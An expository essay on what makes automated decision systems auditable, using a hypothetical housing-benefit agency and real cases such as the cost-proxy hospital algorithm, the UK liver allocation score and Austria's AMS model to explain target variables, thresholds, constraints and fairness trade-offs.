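# Explicit Objectives, Constraints and Thresholds as a Condition for Auditing Automated Decision Systems

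## Automated decision systems and what an audit compares

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about individual cases, or recommends them to a person who makes the final decision. Banks use such systems to issue loans, employers to sort job applicants, and governments to select benefit claims for checking. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes them as self-learning systems and borrows a broad definition from the research group AlgorithmWatch that covers the decision model, the code, the data and the whole environment of use. The breadth is useful, but the restriction to systems that learn is less so, because a program made of hand-written rules can also refuse a claim for help with rent.

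Many of these systems come with a specification, a written statement of the system's objective, constraints and thresholds. Whether an auditor needs one, and how precise it has to be, depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### One claim among 10,000

A hypothetical benefits agency pays a monthly housing allowance. In March it has 10,000 claims and enough reviewers to check 500. Software scores each claim by how likely it is to contain an error. High-scoring claims go to a reviewer, who phones the claimant, asks for documents and corrects the payment if it is wrong.

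Before the software scored any claims, people at the agency recorded several decisions in version 4 of the specification. The objective, which is what the system should achieve, is to find incorrect payments. A model cannot train on "incorrect payment" directly, so the data team chose a measurable substitute, called a target variable, which is whether a reviewer lowered the payment. Managers added two constraints, which are conditions that decisions must meet even if the system finds fewer incorrect payments as a result. No more than 500 claims a month can go to review, and no claim can go back to review within six months of a reviewer clearing it. Managers also set the decision threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, at 0.30.

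Claim 4127 comes from a part-time shop worker who declared earnings of $900 for the month. The employer's payroll record shows $1,050. The software reads both figures, along with the rent, the household size and the number of recent address changes, and the model gives the claim a score of 0.34, meaning it estimates a 34% chance that a reviewer would lower the payment. The score is above the 0.30 threshold, so the software checks the constraints. No reviewer has cleared the claim in the past six months, and only 480 claims reached the threshold in March, which leaves room to review this one, so the software sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer learns that the extra $150 was back pay for January, which the agency's rules do not count towards March, and leaves the payment alone. The system did not malfunction, because about two in three claims with that score are correct if the estimates are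 sound.

A threshold should be written so that it covers a score exactly equal to it, because the treatment of that score otherwise depends on the implementation, according to Google's machine-learning course. Version 4 covers this case with the words "at or above 0.30". Had it said only "threshold: 0.30", two programmers could have treated a score of exactly 0.30 differently, and both could have claimed to follow it.

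The model is only one part of a decision system, and auditors sometimes overlook the rest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, describes an audit of melanoma-classification software that claimed to cover the system but measured only the model, using metrics such as sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model catches). The same kind of audit at the agency would measure how well the scores identify wrong payments, but it would miss a faulty queue that lost every tenth claim on the way to the reviewers.

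### Numbers that people choose and numbers that training sets

The threshold of 0.30 is a policy parameter because people chose it, and they could have chosen 0.25. The weight of an address change in the model is a learned parameter because training set it. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, describes the usual training procedure as a search that repeatedly adjusts a model's free parameters to improve its performance on a dataset, by some chosen measure. Nobody at the agency decided how much a second change of address should count; training derived that weight from the record of past reviews.

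Learned parameters and policy parameters are not completely separate. People choose the dataset and the performance measure, and those choices shape every learned parameter. A team can also have a program calculate the threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) defines a family of thresholds that depend only on a model's predictive performance and on numbers from outside the model, such as a cost ratio or a target sensitivity. No manager picks 0.30 in that case, but somebody still has to supply the cost ratio, so the cost ratio becomes the policy parameter that an auditor has to look for.

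The proportion of policy parameters in the system depends on how the agency builds the scorer. It could write the rules by hand, such as adding 0.2 if declared and recorded earnings differ by more than 10% and 0.1 for each change of address. Every number would be a policy parameter, and a clerk could work out the score for claim 4127 on paper. A trained model like the one above has a handful of policy parameters and perhaps thousands or millions of learned ones. Developers accept this because, in Nyrup's account, they turn to machine learning when they lack a procedure they could program explicitly.

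The agency could also give a page of written instructions to a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. One instruction might be to send a claim to review if the evidence of earnings looks inconsistent and the claimant has not explained why. People wrote the whole page, as they did the hand-written rules, but it contains no numbers, so the model's learned parameters determine whether $900 against $1,050 "looks inconsistent". Reading the instruction is therefore not enough to predict what the system will do with claim 4127.

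### Condition and criterion

An audit compares how things are (the condition) with how they should be (the criterion). The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as a determination that the two differ. The US Government Accountability Office's *Requirements* for evidence and findings, which apply to auditors of public programmes, add the cause and effect of the difference where the audit's purpose calls for them.

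Suppose that 12 of the agency's 480 high-scoring claims never reached a reviewer. The criterion is the line in version 4 that sends claims scoring 0.30 or above to review, and the condition is that 12 of those claims were not reviewed. The cause might be a file transfer that failed on 9 March. The effect is that 12 payments went out unchecked. Without the line in version 4, an auditor could still record that the 12 claims were not reviewed, but would have no criterion for calling that an error.

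IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, makes suitable criteria a precondition of an engagement, so an auditor cannot simply accept whatever criteria a client offers. If the criteria are unsuitable and cannot be corrected, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they continue.

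To be suitable, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Under the standard, "vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. "Review the riskiest claims first" is unreliable because two competent auditors could look at claim 4127 and disagree about whether the agency complied. "Review every claim scoring 0.30 or above" is reliable, but that does not show that 0.30 was a sensible threshold. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) applies the same requirement to algorithms. Its criteria must let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that the auditor can obtain.

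As a working test, an objective, constraint or threshold is explicit when it is stated precisely enough for someone who did not write it to tell whether a case complies.

### Three audits of the same agency

GAO's *Requirements* for planning an audit list examples of criteria, including the laws that apply to a body and the goals, policies and procedures set by its own officials. An audit against those laws can reach very different conclusions from an audit against the officials' criteria.

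A conformance audit checks that a system follows its specification. At the agency, the auditor uses version 4, the log of scores and the register of reviews to look for claims handled contrary to the threshold. If all 480 claims at or above 0.30 went to a reviewer, no claim below 0.30 did, and the agency respected both constraints, the system passes.

An outcome audit checks the system's results against an outside standard, such as discrimination law. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants have a disability, and 192 of them (9.6%) went to review, compared with 288 (3.6%) of the other 8,000. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the legal test and on what explains the difference. This is a serious question that the conformance audit did not address. The outcome auditor could calculate these rates without reading version 4. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of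 automated hiring tools, which is an audit of this general kind, and Lam and colleagues derive their example criteria from that law.

However, an outcome audit is possible only if the outside standard exists. For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that no set of criteria is universally accepted or detailed enough. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for continuous assurance, distinguishes the two audits in much the same way, as verification against policy and thresholds and validation against external acceptance criteria.

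An auditor can also examine the specification itself. Version 4 is then the condition, and the auditor needs a criterion from elsewhere, perhaps from the statute that created the allowance. If the statute requires the agency to pay everyone the right amount, version 4 is incomplete, because its target variable records an error only when a reviewer lowered a payment, so underpayments are never counted.

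Mökander and colleagues, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, argue that serious errors in automated decision systems usually come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The GAO guidance likewise lists poorly designed policies and criteria among the common causes of audit findings. A conformance audit cannot catch such flaws because it takes the specification as given.

Mökander and colleagues instead classify audits by whether the auditor examines the rationale behind decisions, the source code, or the effects of the outputs. This classification can be combined with the earlier one, since an auditor might read the agency's source code either to check conformance or to look for a variable that the law forbids.

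### What makes something auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system and the processes around it to be evaluated by outsiders, systematically and independently, for compliance with predefined standards. The definition rightly doesn't require the system to be transparent or explainable. An auditor can confirm that claim 4127 scored 0.34 and went to review without knowing why the model gave it that score.

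*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies the word "auditable" to individual claims about a system. The paper is about AI agents (programs that take actions such as sending email), but its definition also works for automated decision systems. A claim is auditable when its author has fixed four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our system treats claimants fairly" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. "Under version 4, every claim that scored 0.30 or above in March went to a reviewer" can be auditable, once the agency names the software's score log, the review office's register and the finance department's payment ledger as the records, and states how they determine the verdict.

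An auditor can find the statement contradicted, supported or undecidable. One high-scoring claim missing from a complete register contradicts it. To find it supported, the auditor also needs evidence that the score log left nothing out, taken from a record that the scoring software does not write. If the ledger shows 10,000 payments and the log only 9,940 scores, 60 payments are unaccounted for. Unless another claim already contradicts the statement, the verdict is then "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

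The claim-by-claim definition is the more practical of the two, because an audit may be able to check a system's threshold but not its fairness. It also exposes a difficulty with the language-model version of the agency, whose rule "looks inconsistent" is semantic. Zhao and colleagues class semantic rules, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, among the things an audit cannot check even when every record is present.

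### Explicit, open, comprehensible

An explicit specification may be unpublished, and even if it is published, the people it affects may be unable to use it. Nyrup distinguishes explicitness from openness and comprehensibility. Openness means that the right audience can get the information, and comprehensibility means that this audience can understand and use it. Explicitness means that whoever is communicating the information is aware of it and can articulate it, and Nyrup treats this as a precondition of the other two. Nyrup's definition of explicitness depends on the audience, because the articulation must be good enough to achieve openness and comprehensibility. The auditor's test above requires only that a second person, who may be a specialist, could judge compliance.

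A specification can be precise without being public. Version 4 is precise, and the agency's managers and programmers all have copies, but the shop worker behind claim 4127 cannot get one. An auditor can get a copy by signing a confidentiality agreement. IAASB tests whether criteria are available to the intended users separately from whether they are suitable, and it allows criteria that only those users can see, such as the terms of a contract. Lam and colleagues want publicly accessible criteria, so that readers of an audit report know what the auditor measured the system against. An auditor can carry out a conformance audit using a confidential specification, but the shop worker then learns very little from hearing that the system passed.

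If the agency published everything, including version 4 and the model's weights, the shop worker could download a file of 40,000 numbers. A statistician could use it to recompute the 0.34. The information would be open to the shop worker but not comprehensible, because they could not use it to decide whether the review letter was worth disputing.

An agency also cannot publish the reason for a threshold if nobody there knows it. Suppose a contractor left 0.30 in the software as a default setting, and no one now employed at the agency knows what balance of errors it was supposed to achieve. The threshold is explicit, and the agency can print it on every letter it sends, but it cannot explain why the threshold is 0.30.

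## Stating the objective and the outcome that stands for it

The housing agency wanted to find incorrect payments but trained its model to predict lowered ones. Turning an aim like this into something a model can predict is called problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and settles for predicting who will miss a loan payment.

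The result has six parts. The aim is what the organisation wants, in ordinary words. The construct is the condition or quality the aim is about, which usually nobody can observe directly. The target variable stands in for the construct. The time horizon is the period over which the team measures the target, and the population is the set of cases the model learns from. The loss function is the formula that scores how wrong each prediction is, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss small. People at the agency could have chosen differently at every step.

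| Part | What the agency chose | What it could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find incorrect payments | Prevent hardship from incorrect payments |
| Construct | The payment differs from the correct amount | The payment is wrong by more than $50 |
| Target variable | A reviewer lowered the payment | A reviewer changed the payment either way |
| Time horizon | 30 days after the review | A year, so that appeals count |
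| Population | Claims that reviewers checked | A random sample of all claims |
| Loss function | Penalty on the estimated probability of an error | The same, with missed errors weighted more heavily |

The choices in the lower rows can change who gets a letter. If claimants win back a fifth of the lowered payments on appeal after the 30-day horizon ends, the training data still label all of those claims as wrong. If reviewers rarely checked pensioners in the past, the data contain little evidence about pensioners.

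The loss function is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the agency decided to predict the size of the overpayment in dollars, claims like 4127 have a 34% chance of an overpayment, and each overpayment is $100. Squared error is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the mean, so a model trained with it would predict about $34. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is zero because about two in three of these claims have no overpayment. A model trained with absolute error would therefore predict $0 for this claim and for every other claim with less than an even chance of an overpayment. The two models would produce very different queues from the same dataset and target variable.

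### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this process on a corporate data science team where one of them worked for six months. The team took on a project for a company, called CarCorp in the paper, that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

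Nobody had a settled definition of a good lead. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed on "financeability", meaning that a given dealer would be likely to finance a given person. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers had told it which ones they approved, so the data scientists said they could not train a model on dealers' decisions.

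The teams then turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the teams defined a good lead as someone with a score above 500. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of that threshold, and for them the models did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

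Each substitution was sensible given the data, but together they changed how the system would affect people. If CarCorp had matched leads to dealers, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. With the credit-score target, people with scores below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers would have financed them. But matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while the credit-score target might have pushed dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas therefore don't conclude that matching was fairer.

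Nobody on the project explicitly debated any of this. The available data and the price of buying more settled most of it. A specification written on the last day could have stated "credit score above 500" precisely and still left out every substitution that led to that target. An auditor who wants to know whether a better target was available needs that history as well as the specification. This is only one project, and it never went live, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the firm's other projects.

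*FairTargetSim* (2024) lets people try the same thing for hiring. The user defines two target variables from one set of psychometric test data, and the tool builds a model for each and shows how the models differ in fairness and performance.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

The best-known case of a harmful target variable comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that helps health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra support to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the software has to identify the patients who would benefit most (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*), but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

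The hospital in the study used two cut-offs for predicted cost. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital referred those below that level but at or above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. The hospital system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, largely because Black patients had less access to care, and the model learned that pattern. The model's task was to predict costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that it did so equally well for both groups.

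The researchers simulated the effect on enrolment, using chronic conditions as a direct measure of need. They repeatedly swapped a healthier white patient above the 97th-percentile threshold for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes this rise to replacing the cost proxy, but the figure comes from these simulated swaps.

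In a separate experiment, the researchers trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model predicts. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (such as emergency visits) and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of patients with the top 3% of scores under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. Because nothing else changed, the difference can only come from the label. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

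*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism is more likely to, because the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias.

An auditor could have found the disparity from scores, race and an independent measure of health, without knowing what the label was. To find the cause, the auditor had to know that the label was total cost, that it was standing in for need, and that equally sick people did not cost the same. Reading the list of inputs would not have helped, since race was not among them. Checking the predictions against the label would have misled the auditor, because the model would have passed. Passi and Barocas warn that accuracy figures cannot reveal a distortion that the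 test data share with the training data.

Two papers differ on whether standard methods would have caught the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends tests of predictive validity, which check whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* implies that cost would have passed such a test, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Cost would pass if the related outcome were another measure of use, or if the tester pooled all patients. But comparing cost with chronic conditions separately for each race is also a validity test, and it is roughly what Obermeyer and colleagues did. The method works if the tester looks at groups separately and picks an outcome close to the construct, which is hard if nobody has written down what the construct is.

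### Five years in place of a lifetime

In March 2018 the United Kingdom began offering most livers from donors who died by brain-stem death to a national list of patients, using a number called the Transplant Benefit Score. Its objective is public. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. It recommended ranking patients by benefit, which is the patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The score calculates this from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

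That definition of benefit has no time limit, but the calculation counts only the first five years. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers set this cap because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a liver transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 15 years with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 37.5 years and the older one 14.3. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 years and the older one 5 − 0.7 = 4.3, so the older patient gets the liver.

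The real score behaves similarly. It gives a median benefit of 1,317 days to patients aged 60 or over and 706 days to those aged 25 to 49 when applied to patient records from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Yet the two groups were about equally ill on the usual measures of liver disease. Predicted survival with a transplant was nearly the same for both, at roughly 1,600 of a possible 1,826 days. The gap came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The cap may not explain all of this, because the waiting-list data could also be biased.

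The score subtracts how long a patient would survive without a liver transplant from how long they would survive with one. If survival after a transplant hardly varies between patients, the score mostly ranks them by how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the main argument for the new system was that it took account of survival after the transplant.

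The score should still reduce deaths on the list, which is half of the stated objective, because it prioritises people who will die soon. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that waiting-list mortality fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in the years after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

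### Ten years from warning to redesign

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the developers through official channels that capping survival at five years would underestimate what younger patients gain. The group could predict this because it knew the scheme's time horizon.

The developers left the cap in place when they updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to correct a different fault. The model had predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, and so rarely offered them livers. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) described that kind of fault in the *Lancet*. The *Financial Times* brought the age effect to public attention in November 2023 with the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. She had asked the health service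 how the score worked, and staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team, and saw how age affected the result.

A liver specialist overstated the problem in telling the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that younger patients can score high enough, but not that they have an equal chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* relays a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

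In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded to a formal review of the scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they asked the scheme to give more weight to life-years beyond the five-year cap, use a calculation that patients could understand, and count quality of life on the waiting list. Someone who fully accepts the published objective should still want to fix the cap, because it measures that objective poorly. But quality of life was never part of the objective, so counting it means deciding that the scheme is for more than survival.

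According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply of September 2025, the review committee's draft report recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that a score based on need should include quality of life. It also recommended refining the scheme's objectives, giving people a tool to calculate scores, and introducing appeals. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. The replacement still had to be built, ten years after the patient group's warning. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, is one of the two people leading the implementation.

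### Objectives that are hard to classify

The working group's instruction to find the fewest deaths and the longest survival is clearly worded, but it sets two goals with no rate for trading one against the other. Suppose one design leads to 50 deaths on the list and 10,000 years of life, and another to 60 deaths and 10,400 years. Two people who had both read the policy could choose different designs. The working group did not have to make this choice. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations comparing allocation by need, by expected outcome and by benefit, a benefit model both reduced deaths and maximised life-years. The wording was good enough to choose among those options, but it may not be for the redesign, where quality of life could conflict with survival. Organisations sometimes leave the rate out because people who disagree about it can still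 accept the wording.

An objective can also be exact and wrong. "Total medical cost next year" leaves almost no room for interpretation, and two analysts with the same billing records would compute the same number. Survival capped at five years is also explicit. Objectives that turn out badly should still be called explicit, because their precision allows someone to show that they are wrong. Nobody could have proved that the goal "help the patients who need it most" disadvantaged Black patients, because nothing in that wording does.

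The hardest case is an objective that exists only in the training labels. CarCorp's first plan would have produced one by training a model on dealers' past approvals, when the company's analysts did not fully understand how dealers made those decisions. "Predict whether this dealer would approve this person" sounds precise, and the approvals could be checked against records. But the model would have learned whatever the dealers were looking for, whether steady income or a familiar surname, without anyone at CarCorp writing it down. The same would happen at the housing agency if it trained a model to copy which claims its most experienced reviewer used to select.

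Labels of this kind record past decisions but don't state a standard for making them. An auditor can still examine them by asking other reviewers to judge a sample of the old cases without seeing the original decisions. If the reviewers mostly agree with the record, there is probably a common standard that somebody could write down. If they don't, the model's objective is to imitate a particular person, and the specification should name that person's decisions as the target.

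These cases suggest a test for whether an objective is explicit enough to inspect. A competent person who did not build the system receives the written objective and the raw case records, but not the training labels, and tries to work out the target value for 100 past cases. For "lead quality", they could not start. For "expected survival", they would have to guess when to stop counting, and their numbers would differ from the developers' until somebody told them about the five-year limit. For "credit score above 500", they would match the developers wherever the records give a range entirely above or below 500, but they could not classify a person whose recorded range is 476–525.

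The next step is to give them two candidate models' predictions, along with the actual outcomes, and ask which model better meets the objective. They can answer only if the document states the loss function and, where there are several goals, how much of one is worth giving up for another.

The last thing to check is what the target stands for, and which other records would show that it no longer does. The care-management software could pass the earlier checks with the single line "minimise squared error in next year's total cost", but to pass this one the document must also state that cost is a substitute for medical need. An auditor would then know to count chronic conditions.

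## Stating constraints and decision thresholds

Once the housing agency has a probability for each claim, it still has to decide which claims to review. Mathematicians treat a choice like this as constrained optimisation, which means finding the option that does best on an objective among those that satisfy every constraint. Let pᵢ be the estimated probability that claim i contains an error, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agency reviews the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Version 4 of the specification then becomes:

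Maximise the sum of pᵢxᵢ over all 10,000 claims,

subject to: the sum of xᵢ is at most 500, and xᵢ = 0 for every claim that a reviewer cleared in the past six months.

The sum of pᵢxᵢ is the number of errors that reviewers can expect to find. To maximize it, the agency would set aside the recently cleared claims and review the 500 remaining claims with the highest scores.

In March, however, the agency reviewed only 480 claims and left 20 places empty, because no other claim reached the 0.30 threshold. If its only aim were to find errors, it should have filled those places, since even a claim with a 5% chance of an error adds a little to the sum. The threshold makes sense only if needless reviews also count against the objective, and version 4 doesn't count them. Writing the problem out makes this omission easier to notice.

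### Constraints and penalties

The six-month rule in version 4 is a hard constraint. If a reviewer cleared a claim in January and it scores 0.95 in March, the agency cannot review it again, however likely an error now looks.

The agency could instead use a penalty, such as subtracting 0.40 from the score of every recently cleared claim. The claim at 0.95 would drop to 0.55 and still go to review, while one at 0.60 would drop to 0.20 and not be reviewed. Such a penalty is part of the objective, because a large enough gain can outweigh it.

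Under the hard constraint, an auditor can treat a single repeat review in the log as a breach. Under the penalty, the auditor needs the 0.40 figure and has to redo the subtraction before calling anything a breach. The instruction "Avoid repeat reviews where possible" could describe either, so an auditor who found 30 repeat reviews could not tell whether the agency had complied.

### A threshold from two costs

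Suppose a review costs $40 in staff time whatever it finds, and a missed error costs the agency $400. The cost of a false positive (cFP) is the $40 spent on a needless review. The cost of a false negative (cFN) is $360, which is the $400 loss minus the $40 saved by not reviewing the claim.

For a claim with error probability p, a review is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × cFN. The agency should review when

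(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN, which rearranges to p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

Costs of 40 and 360 are in the ratio 1 to 9, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Claim 4127, at 0.34, is well above it. In units of one needless review, the expected cost is 0.66 for reviewing the claim and 3.06 for ignoring it.

The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities of error. If only 5% of the claims scoring 0.10 contain errors, the agency will review many claims that aren't worth the cost of reviewing. The formula also assumes that every error costs the same, whether the overpayment is $10 or $1,000.

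Whose costs the agency counts matters at least as much. The $40 covers the reviewer's time but not the morning the shop worker spends looking for payslips. If the agency valued that time at $50 per review, each review would cost $90 and the threshold would rise to 90 / 400 = 0.225.

An auditor can also use the formula to work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.30 is right when the two costs are in the ratio 3 to 7. If the agency's file lists costs of 1 and 9 as the reason for 0.30, the auditor has found an inconsistency without examining any claims.

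### A threshold from a staff limit

Many organisations base a threshold on how many cases their staff can handle. If the agency reviewed the 500 highest-scoring claims each month, the threshold would be the score of the 500th claim. Suppose that score was 0.29 in March. In April a new payroll feed reveals more mismatched earnings, and the 500th claim scores 0.45. A claim identical to 4127 would go to a reviewer in March but not in April, although nobody had changed the policy.

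At a threshold of 0.29, the agency acts as if a missed error were 2.4 times as serious as a needless review, and at 0.45, only 1.2 times as serious. Nobody at the agency chose either ratio or believes that missed errors became half as serious in April.

A staff limit is still a good reason for a threshold, provided it is recorded in the file as the reason. The true costs are then useful for judging the limit itself. With costs of $40 and $360, reviewing one more claim at 0.45 would save, on average, 0.45 × 360 − 0.55 × 40 = $140 after paying for the reviewer's time. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the constraint, and a manager could use it to argue for hiring another reviewer.

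Version 4 has both a fixed threshold and a cap, and they conflict in April. If 800 claims score 0.30 or above, the agency cannot review them all and stay within the cap of 500. A constraint takes priority by definition, so the cap applies, but version 4 has no rule for choosing which 500 claims to review. The agency could comply by choosing the highest scores, the oldest claims or a random sample, and each method would send letters to different people.

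### Constraints that no system can meet together

More reviewers would resolve that conflict, but some constraints conflict however many reviewers there are. Suppose managers want the system to treat shift workers and pensioners equally, and write three constraints into version 5. In both groups, reviews must be equally likely to find an error, the system must miss the same share of errors, and people with correct payments must face the same chance of a review.

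An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, in work prompted by the dispute over the reoffending-prediction tool COMPAS, shows why this fails:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's claims that contain an error. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of reviews that find an error. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of errors that the system misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it sends to review. The identity follows from counting claims. The system catches errors in (1 − FNR) × p of the group's claims, and for each error caught it sends an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV correct claims to review. Multiplying these gives the share of the group's claims that are reviewed needlessly, and dividing by 1 − p, the share that are correct, gives the false positive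 rate.

Suppose 30% of shift workers' claims contain errors, because their earnings change every week, compared with 10% of pensioners' claims. Suppose also that the positive predictive value (PPV) is set at 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) at 0.4 for both groups.

| | Shift workers | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 300 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 180 | 60 |
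| Needless reviews | 120 | 40 |
| Correct claims | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

Among people with correct payments, shift workers are almost four times as likely to face a review as pensioners. When the two groups have different base rates of error, this gap disappears only if every review finds an error or the system catches none.

The agency can close the gap by giving up one of the other constraints, but both options have serious drawbacks. To lower the shift workers' rate to 4.4% while 60% of reviews still find an error, it would have to catch about 47 of their 300 errors instead of 180. To raise the pensioners' rate to 17.1% while still catching 60 of their errors, it would have to review about 154 correct claims, which would inconvenience pensioners without benefiting anyone. Only 28% of pensioners' reviews would then find an error.

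All three constraints are explicit, so an auditor could test each one exactly, but would report a breach every time. A specification with several constraints therefore needs an order of priority or a tolerance for each. Before the agency adopts the constraints, somebody should also check that a system could meet them all together.

An agency could also put fairness in the objective and trade it off against other goals. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast this approach, common among economists, with computer scientists' habit of constraining the prediction model. They report that, under their assumptions, a decision-maker who cares about equity should leave the predictions unchanged and adjust only the rule that turns them into decisions, because constraining the model can discard useful information.

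Managers at the agency might count a needless review of a shift worker double, because the worker can lose a day's pay. The threshold for shift workers then becomes 2 / (2 + 9) = 0.18, and the threshold for pensioners stays at 0.10. An auditor can read both numbers and ask who chose them, which is harder when a fairness adjustment made during training is spread across thousands of learned parameters. However, the law may forbid separate thresholds for some groups. Rambachan and colleagues also warn that their result may not apply where nobody has defined the outcome precisely, as with the hospital software that predicted cost.

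### The Austrian employment service's two cut-offs

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), published its thresholds and part of the model behind them. It had been developing a system since 2016 to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and advisers would have had to use it from January 2021, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's supreme administrative court. AMS expected the system to help it spend its support budget more efficiently. Outside providers would look after people with low chances, which would free advisers' time for people with medium chances.

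*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes how the model sorted jobseekers into three groups. Jobseekers went into the high group if the model gave them more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. They went into the low group if it gave them less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days of work in the next 24 months. Everyone else went into the medium group.

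The published equation covers the seven-month forecast for newly registered people with a complete employment record. It adds up a number for each characteristic to get a total, s, and converts this into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The starting point is a young Austrian man with basic schooling and a steady record of service work, who lives in a district with a good labour market. His total is 0.10, which gives a probability of 52%. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, a health impairment subtracts 0.67, and being 50 or older subtracts 0.70. The same man at 50 would have a probability of 35%.

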